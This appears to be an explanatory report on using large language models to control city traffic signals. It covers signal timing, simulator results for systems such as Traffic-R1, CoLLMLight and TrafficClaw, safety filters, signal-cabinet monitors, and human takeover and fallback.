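# Human takeover and fallback in urban traffic control by large language models

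## How city traffic signals are controlled and where a language model comes in

Large language models (LLMs) are trained on text and can turn a description of traffic into a decision, a plan or an explanation. Since 2023, researchers have tried using them to control city traffic signals. A model can make a bad decision, respond too late or stop responding, but the intersection still needs a working signal. A person can then take control of the lights from the model (human takeover), or the equipment can switch automatically to a simpler controller (fallback).

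Almost none of the evidence comes from live streets. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 127 reports by how thoroughly each tested its model. Ninety-seven were offline or simulation tests with a quantitative reference, 26 were working illustrations without one, three were designs on paper, and one was a supervised trial of a system called Traffic-R1 on live streets. None documented routine operation. The count includes transit and freight, so only some of the reports concern traffic signals. Signals on real streets run on conventional control, meaning control without an LLM, and both takeover and fallback depend on that older equipment.

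### Timing a four-phase intersection

In papers on LLM control, a phase usually means a set of non-conflicting traffic movements that get green at the same time. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), a standard American reference, uses the term slightly differently, for a timing unit that serves one or more movements, so two compatible phases can run at the same time.

The running example is a four-phase intersection that Wei, Wang and Yang (2026) simulated in *Virtual Traffic Police*. They let each green last between 15 and 45 seconds, raised the minimum to 30 seconds on the through phases when pedestrians were crossing, and set the yellow to three seconds. The table adds two seconds of red clearance after each yellow and, in the last two columns, an invented fixed plan.

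| Phase | Minimum green | Maximum green | Green in the example plan | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East–west through | 15 s (30 s with pedestrians) | 45 s | 35 s | 40 s |
| East–west left turn | 15 s | 45 s | 15 s | 20 s |
| North–south through | 15 s (30 s with pedestrians) | 45 s | 35 s | 40 s |
| North–south left turn | 15 s | 45 s | 15 s | 20 s |

The cycle is one complete run through the phases, here 120 seconds. The split is the part of the cycle given to one phase, including its yellow and red clearance. The split for east–west through traffic is a third of the cycle. The limits in the table allow a cycle as short as 80 seconds when there are no pedestrians, or 110 seconds when pedestrians use both crossings. The longest cycle they allow is 200 seconds.

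Minimum green gives drivers time to react to the change and keeps the green from ending sooner than they expect. A minimum green that is too short raises the risk of rear-end collisions. The US Federal Highway Administration's archived *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* lists 7 to 15 seconds as typical for through traffic on a main road with a speed limit of 40 mph or less. Yellow warns drivers that the right of way is about to change. Red clearance, often called all-red, then holds back the next phase while vehicles that entered on yellow leave the intersection.

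The yellow and red clearance times both come from simple mechanics. In the guide, the yellow time is the driver's reaction time plus the approach speed divided by twice the braking rate. At 30 mph, with one second to react and braking at 10 feet per second squared, that is 3.2 seconds. The red clearance time is the width of the intersection plus the length of a car, all divided by speed, which gives two seconds for a 70-foot intersection at 30 mph. A long queue changes neither figure, so there is no traffic reason for any controller to shorten them.

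Pedestrian clearance time is the crossing distance divided by walking speed. At 3.5 feet per second, an 80-foot crossing takes 23 seconds. Adding seven seconds of walk signal beforehand means the green must last 30 seconds, which is still too short for some slow walkers. Wei and colleagues assigned elderly pedestrians a speed of 0.7 metres per second. At that speed, a person covers 21 metres in 30 seconds and is still three metres from the far kerb.

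Offset matters only when intersections are coordinated. It is the delay between a green at one intersection and the matching green at the next, measured against a common clock. For intersections 400 metres apart and traffic moving at 50 km/h, the right offset is about 29 seconds, and a driver who keeps to that speed meets a series of green lights. If a model or a police officer extends a green at one intersection, this can disrupt the series for drivers downstream.

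### Conventional control

Fixed-time control repeats a plan that an engineer set in advance, often with different plans for different hours and days. It needs no detectors, so detector failures don't affect it, but it cannot respond to an unexpected surge in traffic. *Chat2SPaT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes it as still the most common strategy among traffic agencies, mainly because of its low cost and reliability.

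Actuated control uses detectors to call and extend a phase. The green ends when no vehicle arrives for a set interval, or at its maximum length if traffic keeps coming and someone is waiting on a conflicting phase. According to FHWA, a detector normally fails by calling continuously, so its phase runs to the maximum in every cycle. The intersection still works, but traffic moves through it more slowly.

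Adaptive control recalculates signal timings from measured traffic instead of following time-of-day plans. The classic examples are SCOOT and SCATS, which cities around the world use. Newer research versions predict traffic and optimise the timings for that prediction, or use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for results such as shorter queues.

Max-pressure control is an adaptive method with a rule short enough to write down. At each decision it gives green to the phase with the highest pressure:

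pressure = sum, over the phase's movements, of c × (queue on the incoming lane − queue on the lane it feeds)

The weight c is the rate at which the lane can discharge vehicles. Suppose every weight is 1 and there is one lane in each direction. Eastbound traffic has 12 vehicles waiting and 2 on the exit lane, and westbound has 10 and 4, so east–west pressure is 10 + 6 = 16. North–south pressure is 14, so east–west gets the green. If a crash then blocks the eastbound lane, its queue can only grow, and the rule keeps giving the green to vehicles that cannot move. Setting that lane's weight to zero cuts east–west pressure to 6 and gives north–south the green. The controller cannot detect the crash from queue lengths alone, and several researchers see a use for an LLM here.

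### From the detector to the control room

Loops in the road, radar or cameras detect vehicles and send the data to the local controller, a computer in a roadside cabinet that runs the signals at one intersection. The controller applies the timing settings and turns the lamps on and off through electrical switches, while a separate monitor in the cabinet checks for conflicting greens. A city's local controllers usually connect to a traffic management centre, where operators watch and change signals across the network. An LLM can be used at several points in this system, but its decisions change the lights only through the equipment in the cabinet.

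People already do much of the work of signal control by hand. Engineers enter signal plans into specialist software phase by phase, and one intersection often needs several plans. Even actuated and adaptive systems need a background plan that sets the default order of phases. *Integrating LLMs with ITS* (2025) reports that control-room operators learn the job through long training and end up with diverse, unstructured methods. Two experienced operators may therefore handle the same jam differently, which makes "manual control" an imprecise baseline for comparison.

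Human takeover is ordinary practice in traffic signal control and predates LLM controllers. According to Wei and colleagues, the usual response to crashes and roadworks is to send a police officer to the intersection to control the signal based on conditions there. They fairly call this slow and labour-intensive, but the officer also sees things that no detector reports.

### Three places for a language model

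In the most direct use, the model chooses every phase. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023) proposed this early on in *LLMLight* and described it as the first direct use of LLMs to make signal decisions. Their program counts the queuing and approaching vehicles on each incoming lane and writes the counts out as text. It adds a description of the intersection, the permitted phases, and advice to favour long queues and pay less attention to distant vehicles. The model reasons in words and then names the next phase.

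Lai and colleagues also trained their own model, LightGPT. They had GPT-4 control simulated intersections and kept its reasoning only where a separately trained network rated the chosen phase best. LightGPT learned to imitate those examples, then was trained further to favour choices that the network scored higher. It was attractive as a controller that could handle unfamiliar traffic and give a reason for each decision. However, the advice in the prompt is close to what queue-based controllers already do. Wang and colleagues also point to a later benchmark in which LLMs using a similar idea did far worse than max-pressure.

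Others have built on the design. In *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier LLM controllers for fixed signal durations and for hallucination, meaning confident but false output, and added queue forecasts for each phase. In *CoLLMLight*, Yuan, Lai and Liu (2026) had models at neighbouring intersections cooperate. All this work operates on a time scale of seconds. In the running example, a decision is due every 20 to 50 seconds and is useless if it arrives late.

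A model can instead adjust a conventional controller that still switches the signals. Wei and colleagues prefer this because replacing signal equipment is expensive, LLMs respond too slowly for phase changes, and a hallucination could give a blocked road a green light. In their system, the LLM receives the time, place and type of an incident, looks up similar past cases and changes the weights in a max-pressure or predictive controller. The LLM can take minutes to do this because the controller keeps running the signals with its old weights in the meantime.

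In their tests, the arrangement cut average delay under max-pressure from 306 to 232 seconds when a simulated crash blocked a whole approach in heavy traffic, but only from 140 to 135 seconds for roadworks. In a worked example without the store of past cases, the model gave a blocked lane a weight of 0.5 when the correct weight was zero. The model's slower role therefore deals with the timing problem but leaves a milder form of the hallucination problem. The models were DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which are well behind current models, so the size of the error may be out of date.

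Systems divide the work between the LLM and other components in different ways. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) has a conventional or learned controller generate candidate actions. The LLM then diagnoses congestion and recommends adjustments, and fixed constraints check the final action. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes iLLM-TSC, in which an LLM reviews each phase that a reinforcement-learning controller proposes and so has to work on a timescale of seconds.

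The third use is to write plans or programs in advance. In *Chat2SPaT*, an engineer describes a plan in ordinary English or Chinese, the LLM turns the description into structured data, and conventional scripts calculate the timings. The scripts also flag conflicting movements and pedestrian intervals that are too short. The tool produced the right plan for more than 94% of 306 test descriptions. An error rate of just under 6% would be intolerable in a model that switches the lights directly, but planning normally takes place over a day or longer, so an engineer can read the plan before it reaches a signal cabinet. Programs written in advance can be checked in the same way, but events their author did not foresee can still occur while they are running. Li and colleagues cite a comparison in which control routines generated by an LLM improved average delay but handled an emergency worse than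 hand-written priority rules.

Researchers disagree about where a language model fits best. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) finds support for using these models for explanation, strategy suggestions and bounded changes to controller settings, but none for the claim that they control signals better than specialist methods. Wang and colleagues also see more promise in the near future for helping engineers than for replacing signal algorithms. The evidence for letting a model choose signal phases directly comes mainly from simulation.

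Most of that work uses one of two simulators, SUMO or CityFlow. Both simulate individual vehicles moving through a road network. At every step, the controller under test receives the state of the simulated lanes and sets the signals, the vehicles respond, and the program records delays and queues. Lai and colleagues used CityFlow, while Wei and colleagues ran an hour of morning-peak traffic in SUMO. A simulator can test two controllers on identical traffic, which is impossible on a real street, and a bad decision hurts nobody. By default, though, it does not include the staff. Wei and colleagues aimed to relieve police officers but compared their system only with unassisted controllers and simpler LLM versions, not with an officer working the lights.

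### Who has authority over the signals

Published systems use different names for the division of authority between model and person, and no standard defines them. Han and colleagues use "process intervention" for people guiding an agent during a task and "post-hoc evaluation" for people judging its output afterwards. Li and colleagues record a system's "action authority" separately from how well tested it is, since a tool's maturity doesn't determine how much power it has to act. *TrafficClaw* (2026), which presents an LLM agent for control across a whole city, leaves "human-in-the-loop operations" to future work. This report uses four plainer terms, all illustrated by the same example. Just after five in the afternoon, a crash blocks one eastbound lane at the example intersection, where an LLM is adjusting a max-pressure controller.

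In autonomous mode, the model's decisions take effect within fixed limits without a person's approval. A camera system reports the crash, the model sets the blocked lane's weight to zero, and the controller gives north–south traffic the green at the next decision. An operator may see this on a screen. A safety filter, which is fixed code, still blocks or trims any change that breaks a timing or conflict rule.

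In feedback mode, the model proposes a signal change and a person approves, corrects or rejects it, either before or after it takes effect. For example, the model suggests moving five seconds of green from east–west to north–south through traffic for the next half hour. The operator knows that a fire engine is coming from the west and delays the change until it has passed. If the change had already taken effect, the operator could have reversed it on review. When operators don't have time to reverse changes, review after the fact is hard to distinguish from an autonomous mode in which changes are well logged.

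A human takeover begins when a person takes control of the signals from the model. An operator can do this from the traffic management centre, or a police officer can do it at the signal cabinet. The model's output then no longer reaches the lamps until someone hands control back. An officer can hold a red light for as long as a tow truck needs, regardless of any signal plan.

Fallback is an automatic switch to a simpler controller when the model or its inputs fail. Suppose the connection to the model drops two minutes after the crash. The local controller stops waiting for new weights and runs the 120-second fixed plan. The lights keep changing safely, but an engineer designed that plan for an ordinary afternoon, so it gives the eastbound side its full 35 seconds even though one lane is at a standstill. A person may still have to take over because the fixed plan doesn't account for the crash.

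## Autonomous mode: how well models choose signals on their own

In autonomous mode, a safety filter lets through any legal signal change, including one that makes traffic worse. Researchers usually judge a model by the average travel time it achieves in a simulator. Individual mistakes are hard to see in that average and easier to see by following one decision from start to finish.

### One decision from start to finish

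In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to choose signal phases and published a sample of its input. As in LLMLight, a program supplies the number of vehicles in each lane as text, listed under the phase that would release that lane. In the sample, the entry for east–west through traffic has two vehicles queuing on the east side, one queuing on the west, and one approaching from the east. The model writes out its reasoning and then puts one of the listed phases in a box. Another program reads the box, and the signal goes through yellow and red clearance to the new green. In their simulator, each green lasts 15 seconds and the change between phases takes five, so the process repeats every 20 seconds.

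The counts can be wrong before the model receives them, because detectors on a street only estimate the numbers that a simulator supplies exactly. Missing data can be harder to notice than wrong data. The prompt that Yuan and colleagues wrote for CoLLMLight lists only lanes with vehicles and adds that any neighbouring lane left out has little traffic. If a neighbour's data never arrived, a jammed road could look empty. Their sample data also includes lanes up to 115% full, although they define occupancy as a share between 0 and 1. The model repeated these figures in its reasoning without comment, though a simple range check would have flagged them.

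The reply may also be unusable because it has no box or names a phase the intersection does not have, which software can detect at once. Zou and colleagues tried to make such replies rarer by tying part of the training reward to following the format exactly. The fixed list of phases also limits the harm from a bad choice, since no phase on it gives conflicting movements a green light at the same time. *LIDSA* (2026), a design for intersections without signals, has no such list, so the model must decide which vehicle goes first.

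A well-formed answer that rests on bad reasoning is much harder to catch. Yuan and colleagues describe a case from simulated New York in which 36 vehicles were queuing on the north approach and another 36 on the west. One of the lanes beyond the north approach was already full, while the road beyond the west approach was almost empty, so the right choice was east–west. One step earlier, Llama 3.1 8B, a general model without traffic training, had recommended either east–west through traffic or north–south left turns. It then chose north–south through traffic and wrote that its earlier guidance supported this. This broke the prompt's top-priority rule, which was never to let the lanes beyond an approach fill up, so an instruction in a prompt cannot replace a safety filter.

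CoLLMLight, which Yuan and colleagues trained from the same Llama model, chose correctly, but its reasoning included the false statement that the previous east–west green had shortened the queue in the full lane beyond the north approach. According to the figures in its prompt, that queue had grown from 17 vehicles to 19. The error did no harm this time, but an operator who relied on the explanation would have been misinformed about traffic at the junction.

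Four transportation researchers rated 100 of CoLLMLight's outputs, giving them an average of 4.73 out of 5 overall and 4.74 for the validity of the reasoning. But Yuan and colleagues report only the average and spread of the scores, so readers can't tell how many explanations contained a factual error like this one.

Common training methods do little to prevent such errors. Zou and colleagues first rewarded their model for matching an expert's choice. They then rewarded it for short queues and waits over a whole simulated run, and shared the reward equally:

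reward for one decision = reward for the whole run ÷ number of decisions

A poor decision in a good run therefore receives the same reward as the good decisions around it, and the reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is true. *ProcessLight* (2026) makes the same criticism of training on outcomes alone. To address this, it breaks each decision into steps, ties each step to evidence in the traffic data, and scores the steps separately.

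Finally, a model can take too long to choose a good phase. Yuan and colleagues timed several models with about 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training and a rough measure of a model's size. CoLLMLight took 1.0 second to choose a phase for one intersection and 2.5 seconds when it handled ten at once. LLMLight took 3.6 and 5.1 seconds, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, took 4.8 and 10.4 seconds. The yellow light in their simulator lasts three seconds. CoLLMLight and the untrained Llama model, run in the same framework, chose the next phase within that time in both cases, but LLMLight and the small DeepSeek-R1 took too long in both. Simulators normally wait for the controller's answer, so slow responses don't affect the travel-time results unless researchers build in the delay.

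### Traffic-R1 on the Jinan and Hangzhou networks

Traffic-R1 has 3 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a chip like those in mobile phones. Its training began with 3,000 traffic situations. DeepSeek-R1 suggested an action for each, a simulation checked the effect on vehicle speeds, and two experts from a traffic department reviewed the suggestion and replaced it if it failed. Eleven experts took part in all. Training then continued on a simulated grid of 16 intersections with up to 8,000 vehicles an hour.

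Zou and colleagues tested Traffic-R1 in CityFlow on traffic recorded in two Chinese cities, with 12 intersections in Jinan and 16 in Hangzhou. The model had not trained on either network. They also tested Advanced-CoLight, a reinforcement-learning controller, once after training it on the same practice grid as Traffic-R1 and once after training it on the test data itself. The table gives average travel times in seconds.

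| Traffic data | Fixed-time | Max-pressure | Traffic-R1 | Advanced-CoLight, practice grid | Advanced-CoLight, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 453 | 274 | 270 | 347 | 247 |
| Jinan 2 | 370 | 246 | 240 | 346 | 236 |
| Jinan 3 | 385 | 246 | 238 | 343 | 243 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 498 | 290 | 278 | 485 | 285 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 409 | 350 | 324 | 523 | 323 |

Traffic-R1 cut travel time by 21% to 44% compared with the fixed plan. Max-pressure control, which uses one line of arithmetic and no language model, achieves most of that gain. Traffic-R1's advantage over max-pressure was 1.5% to 7.3%, and it was largest in the busy second Hangzhou test. GPT-4o, a much larger general model from 2024, produced longer travel times than max-pressure on all three Jinan datasets and shorter ones on both Hangzhou datasets.

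In Zou and colleagues' own results, Advanced-CoLight had shorter travel times than Traffic-R1 on three of the five datasets after training on them, with a 23-second advantage in the first Jinan test. This contradicts their claim that Traffic-R1 outperforms all the baselines, including those trained on the test data. In the abstract of the conference version of *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2026) still write that the model outperforms training-intensive reinforcement-learning controllers.

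The two columns of Advanced-CoLight figures differ by exactly 100, 110, 100, 200 and 200 seconds, even to the hundredth of a second in the unrounded results. Separate simulation runs would not normally produce such round differences, so someone should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the size of the gap. Results from Yuan and colleagues support the general pattern. When they moved Advanced-CoLight to unfamiliar networks, it took 393 seconds in Jinan, against 273 for max-pressure.

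A language model is useful here because it works on a new network without local training. A city that already has a good simulation of its streets can instead train a specialist controller, which may well do better.

### Two hundred written incidents

Incidents are a harder test, because most conventional methods, as Wei and colleagues point out, assume that nothing unforeseen happens.

Zou and colleagues condensed incident records from traffic management departments into 200 short descriptions and counted the action that traffic managers had taken as the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 chose that action 93% of the time, a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did so 88% of the time, and Traffic-R1 85%. LLMLight scored 42%, and random choice 25%. LLMLight probably scored low partly because of its training. Zou and colleagues found that teaching a model to imitate signal decisions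 in the LLMLight way weakened its general abilities, which unusual incidents require.

The test measures how well the model agrees with human traffic managers. It cannot show that the managers choose better, because nobody simulated the results of their actions or the model's. Some of the managers' recorded actions are also hard to reconcile from the descriptions alone. After an accident in the eastbound lane, they gave east–west traffic the green, presumably to clear the congestion, but after vehicles spun out in the westbound lane, they gave it to north–south traffic. Each choice may have been right for reasons that the managers could see but the summary leaves out. If so, some of the model's "errors" come from missing information, and the model would need some luck to match every choice.

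The test also requires the model to choose a green signal, even when a police officer would consider holding every approach on red. In one example, a vehicle has struck a pedestrian on the northbound crosswalk, and the test accepts either east–west through traffic or north–south left turns. The model cannot stop all traffic while someone helps the pedestrian, or ask for more information. An 85% score on this test is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would handle a real incident well, and so to when a person should take over.

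Zou and colleagues did measure results in another test, where they made 5% of the vehicles in one Hangzhou dataset emergency vehicles and let the models at neighbouring intersections send each other messages. Emergency vehicles took 216 seconds on average under Traffic-R1, 223 under DeepSeek-R1 and 288 under max-pressure. This is a clear gain over max-pressure, which treats an ambulance like any other car, but many real signals already give emergency vehicles priority by a fixed rule, and the comparison includes no such controller. It also leaves out how much time other drivers lost.

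### Slow reasoning beside a fast decision

Long reasoning can improve the choice of signal phase, but it takes too long to finish before each decision. CoLLMLight, by Yuan and colleagues, therefore runs two processes in parallel at each intersection. The fast process reads the current counts and a stored piece of advice, then chooses a phase. The slow process analyses recent rounds of traffic at the intersection and its neighbours, looks for queues spreading from one to the next, and writes new advice for the following decision. In the New York example, the advice was to release north–south traffic if the road beyond it was clear, and otherwise to release east–west traffic.

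The advice is at least one round old, about 35 seconds in the simulator, so it has to be conditional. The fast process checks the advice against the latest counts, can ignore it, and reports whether it used it. Training rewards short advice that proved useful.

The delay in the advice had almost no effect on travel time. In the first New York test, with 196 intersections, average travel time was 1,000 seconds with stored advice and 1,006 seconds when the signal waited for fresh advice. Without the slow process, it rose to 1,155 seconds. Delaying the advice by one more round in half of all cases raised travel time by 1.7%, and losing the data from one neighbour half the time raised it by 2.8%.

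In Jinan and Hangzhou, the slow reasoning made no real difference. Jinan's average was 267.9 seconds with it and 267.1 without. These networks are smaller and less crowded, so a jam at one intersection spreads less to the next. The fast process's prompt also includes a ranking of the phases by how much waiting time each would save, with an instruction to choose the top one when neighbouring roads have little influence. In light traffic, the language model may therefore be doing little more than repeating the result of a conventional calculation.

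Compared with max-pressure, CoLLMLight reduced travel time by 18% in the first New York test, 14% on a simulated Manhattan network of 1,176 intersections, and only 2% in Jinan. The two larger reductions exceed Traffic-R1's and come from dense networks, where coordination between intersections matters most. On the artificial network where all the learning methods trained, CoLLMLight did worse than DuaLight, a specialist reinforcement-learning method, with an average travel time of 869 seconds against 622. Like Traffic-R1, CoLLMLight was strongest on networks it had not trained on.

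### Six tasks in simulated New York

*TrafficClaw* tests a single agent, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, that controls traffic signals, motorway speed limits, ramp metering (signals that limit how fast cars join a motorway), buses, subways and taxis. The agent works in half-hour periods. It writes and runs code to find where queues are forming, then sets new green times for the whole area rather than choosing the next phase. The system runs the plan in the SUMO simulator and returns the results so the agent can revise it. After each session, the agent stores up to ten short lessons for later use.

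For signals in Manhattan, average travel time was 482.97 seconds with the agent and 481.80 seconds with Webster's method, a classic formula that calculates cycle length and green times from traffic volumes. The difference is within the reported margin of error of 3.74 seconds over three runs. Compared with the formula, the agent's average travel time was about 2.5 seconds longer in Queens and 9 seconds shorter in Brooklyn, where it had not trained.

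The agent did much better at other tasks. Its taxis in Manhattan completed 1,149 trips, compared with 590 under a simple rule that sends each taxi to the nearest passenger. When it controlled buses and signals together, two tasks that affect each other, the average travel time of all vehicles in Manhattan was 5.5% lower than under the classic methods. Signal timing by itself is an old problem with good formulas, which leaves a language model little to improve, but coordinating signals with buses is less settled.

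One reasoning episode takes about 10 seconds, and one trial run in the simulator takes about 114 seconds. Either would be far too slow for choosing each phase, but both fit easily into half an hour. However, the agent tests its plans in the same simulator that scores them, an advantage it would not have on a real street. A city could use this method only with a simulation that closely matched its real traffic. The researchers call the system a decision-support framework and ask for human oversight and a cautious rollout in any practical use.

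*TrafficClaw* also includes the most recent test of general models on signal timing. Gemini-3.1-Pro, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 used the same tools as the trained agent. In Manhattan, all five were 8 to 15 seconds slower than Webster's method. In Queens, four of the five matched or beat it, with MiniMax-M2.5 almost 10 seconds faster. The larger and more expensive models had no consistent lead. Newer models have since overtaken all five and may do better, but Webster's method is free, instant and already close to the best result in Manhattan.

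### How strong the evidence is

The review *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* covers work up to August 2026. It grades 42 groups of related studies on what the model does and, separately, on where researchers tested it.

| Level | Capability (C) | Evidence (E) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Describes or predicts, with no part in a decision | Concept without a measured test |
| 1 | Gives advice that someone else carries out | Fixed or historical data |
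| 2 | Takes a limited action itself | A simulator that responds to the action |
| 3 | Takes an action, observes the result and changes a later decision | A controlled trial in real conditions |
| 4 | (no such level) | Sustained routine operation |

The capability scale does not measure quality. A controller would reach C3 if its observations changed its later choices, even if those choices made every queue longer.

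Fourteen of the 42 groups reached C3. Thirteen of these had only E2 evidence, and the other, a self-driving car, had E3 evidence. No group reached E4. Of the four groups in the category for signal control and public operations, LLMLight and one other signal controller reached C3 with E2 evidence, while the other two stopped at C1 and E1. None of the four had a comparison that isolated the language model's contribution. The reviewers found no thorough testing of robustness and failure in any of the 42 groups.

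One reviewer checked and coded each group, with some help from AI models, so individual grades could be wrong. A repeat check, done without seeing the original labels, reproduced 40 of the 42 capability grades and 37 of the 42 evidence grades. Errors at that rate would not change the overall picture.

The review does not grade Traffic-R1, CoLLMLight or TrafficClaw. By its definitions, the simulator tests of all three would probably count as C3 and E2, because the controllers observe the effects of their actions and adjust. The 200 written incidents would rank lower, at E1, because no traffic responded to the model's answers. Traffic-R1's street trial might qualify as E3, but people revised the model's routine plans before use, so it is mainly evidence about feedback mode.

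## Safety limits and conventional controllers beneath the model

The equipment in the roadside cabinet limits the harm a bad signal decision can do, whether a person or a program made it. A safety filter can stop the decision before it reaches the cabinet. Neither prevents a permitted change that makes traffic worse, so some researchers also have an LLM check the decisions or write a control program in advance.

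### Inside the signal cabinet

Most modern local controllers work through a list of phases. For each phase, according to FHWA's *Traffic Control Systems Handbook*, an engineer enters five intervals: green, yellow and red clearance for vehicles, and "walk" and flashing "don't walk" for pedestrians. Green has a minimum and a maximum, while yellow and red clearance each have one fixed length. The engineer also records which phases conflict, so the controller never runs them together. If a model requests a north–south left turn eight seconds into an east–west green with a 15-second minimum, the controller holds the green for seven more seconds, then runs the yellow and red clearance before making the change.

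A simulator has no signal cabinet to enforce these limits, so they apply only if researchers program them. In HeraldLight, the controller that Guo and colleagues built, the model cannot change the three-second yellow or the two-second red clearance, but it can choose any green up to 40 seconds, with no minimum. In the New York test, its greens were mostly under 20 seconds. A street controller with a 15-second minimum would lengthen the shortest of them, so some of the simulated gain might disappear on a real road.

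The rules on clearance intervals leave a model little freedom. *Steady (Stop-And-Go) Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), from California's transport department (Caltrans), requires a steady yellow after almost every green. Its length may not vary from cycle to cycle within a timing plan. Red clearance may not be shortened or omitted from one cycle to the next, with a narrow exception for some left turns, but a controller may extend it when a detector predicts that a vehicle will run the red. Both intervals may differ between timing plans, as long as engineers calculate them properly. A model that only picks phases therefore does not need to change the yellow, but a model that writes whole plans could set a new yellow length, which someone has to check.

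The separate monitor in the cabinet is a conflict monitor in older equipment and a malfunction management unit in newer equipment. According to the U.S. Access Board, the newer type monitors voltages for conflicts and exchanges data with the controller. It can check for conflicting signals, short or missing clearance intervals, voltages outside the normal range, and loss of the "watchdog" signal that shows the controller is still working. If it finds a fault, it overrides the controller and makes every light flash red, whether the fault began in a language model, the controller's software or a damaged cable.

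Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) requires every signal to have an independent flasher that keeps working even if someone switches off or removes the controller, the monitor or both. During flashing operation, nearly all green lights go dark, and drivers treat a flashing red as a stop sign. *Flashing Operation*, from the Texas transport department (TxDOT), also calls for flashing red on every approach after a malfunction, but allows flashing yellow on a busy main road during maintenance.

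Flashing has drawbacks. In a scheduled switch to flashing, the signal must show yellow before any green turns red, but the monitor may act at any moment, so a driver can see a green turn straight to flashing red. A busy intersection also carries less traffic when every driver has to stop. To restart after flashing red, the signal shows steady red on all sides, for at least six seconds under Caltrans guidance, and then gives the main road a green. It is therefore better for software to stop a bad request before the monitor has to act.

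### The safety filter

Jiazhao Shi describes one such filter in *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction*, published in April 2026. The rule is:

final action = S(controller's candidate, LLM's advice, constraints)

A conventional controller uses a forecast to choose the candidate phase. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network designed for sequences, reads two minutes of traffic data and predicts the next minute. For each phase, the controller computes a weighted sum of the predicted queues, waiting times and lane occupancy, then proposes the phase with the highest total.

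The system requests advice from the LLM only when queues or waiting times have risen sharply or when the top two phases have nearly equal scores. The reply contains an action, a duration, a diagnosis of the traffic, an explanation and a statement of whether the advice is safe. The filter cannot rely on that statement, because it comes from the same model that may have made a mistake in the advice.

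The constraints are the minimum and maximum green times, the exact yellow time, and a set of permitted actions when a pedestrian is waiting or an emergency vehicle is near. The filter, S, passes advice that meets every constraint. Otherwise, it replaces the advice with the nearest permitted action or the controller's candidate.

In Shi's sample data, the north–south green has lasted 25 seconds and the maximum is 45. The LLM recommends 10 more seconds, which is allowed. Suppose it had asked for 30:

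requested green = 25 + 30 = 55 seconds

longest extension allowed = 45 − 25 = 20 seconds

extension after filtering = the smaller of 30 and 20 = 20 seconds

The green ends at 45 seconds and the yellow begins.

Shi doesn't specify when the filter should choose the nearest permitted action and when it should use the candidate, and the two can differ. For example, if the LLM chooses to switch to left turns after five seconds of green and the minimum is 10, the nearest permitted action is to switch five seconds later, but the candidate may be to keep the north–south green going. The filter must also check the candidate, because the controller picks the phase with the highest score regardless of how long it has been green. If the green has already reached the 45-second maximum, a candidate that extends it would break that limit.

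Shi labels all the results as illustrative and writes that actual SUMO output should replace them, so they do not show how the system performs. In these placeholder figures, the design calls the LLM in 18.6% of steps under balanced traffic, 31.4% in a directional peak and 46.9% during a sudden surge. The table lists no constraint violations after filtering, and 4.8% without the filter during the surge.

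Zero violations would be unsurprising even in a real experiment, because a correctly written filter blocks them all, so such a test mainly checks the code. The share of steps that use the LLM would be more informative because it determines how much the signals depend on the model, but it still has to be measured.

### Legal plans that do harm

None of Shi's constraints limits how long a light stays red. At the example intersection, a model could alternate forever between the two phases for through traffic, giving each 45 seconds of green and never giving a green to drivers waiting to turn left. Every green would still be within the limits, every yellow would last three seconds, and no lights would conflict.

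An ordinary actuated controller prevents indefinite waits by serving phases in a set order and skipping only those with nobody waiting. If all four phases run to their maximum, a driver who just misses a green waits 155 seconds, made up of the yellow and red clearance and then three other phases of 50 seconds each. That protection disappears when a model can choose any phase at any time. A filter could restore it by forcing a green for any movement that has waited longer than 155 seconds. But this rule would also give a green to an approach that a crash has completely blocked, so someone would need a way to suspend it.

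HeraldLight may show a milder form of the problem. On the busier Hangzhou dataset, its average travel time was 298 seconds, against 315 for DynamicLight, a reinforcement-learning controller that also varies its green times. But its average waiting time was 120 seconds, against 54. *EvoSignal* (2026), a later study using the same traffic data, defines waiting time as how long currently stopped vehicles have been stationary. The two papers give identical waiting times for fixed-time control, so they probably use the same measure. A few drivers stuck at a long red could raise this figure even while most traffic moves faster. This is a guess, because Guo and colleagues don't report the longest waits.

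A misread incident can also pass the filter. In the earlier max-pressure example, a crash blocks the eastbound lane, which has 12 vehicles waiting and 2 on the exit lane. Suppose a camera system reports the crash in the westbound lane and the LLM sets that lane's weight to zero. East–west pressure falls from 16 to 10, and north–south traffic, with a pressure of 14, gets the green. This looks like the right response, but the eastbound queue keeps growing. Once it reaches 17 vehicles, east–west pressure is 15 and the controller gives the green to the blocked lane, while the open westbound lane still has a weight of zero.

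No timing rule detects this. A detector at the stop line could, without relying on information from the LLM, because it would register no vehicles leaving the eastbound lane during a whole green while westbound traffic crossed normally.

### Virtual Traffic Police

*Virtual Traffic Police*, published in January 2026, deals with misjudged incidents by giving the LLM written knowledge and a second check. The LLM changes the weights in a conventional controller, which still chooses the phases. The controller keeps its own minimum and maximum green times, so even bad weights produce legal signals. Wei and colleagues leave a separate safety filter to future work.

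Each past case in the system's store links an incident to its effect on traffic and to a suitable change in the controller. The system searches the store first for similar incidents and then for cases with similar effects, because roadworks and a crash may look different in a report but close the same lane. With these cases in its prompt, the LLM works out which lanes the incident affects and sets their weights. In the tests, the store held three crash cases and three roadworks cases.

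A second call to the LLM then checks whether the predicted effect makes sense, whether each weight changed in the right direction and by the right amount, and whether only the affected lanes changed. Each check scores 1 or 0, and the system multiplies the scores, so the whole answer fails if any check fails.
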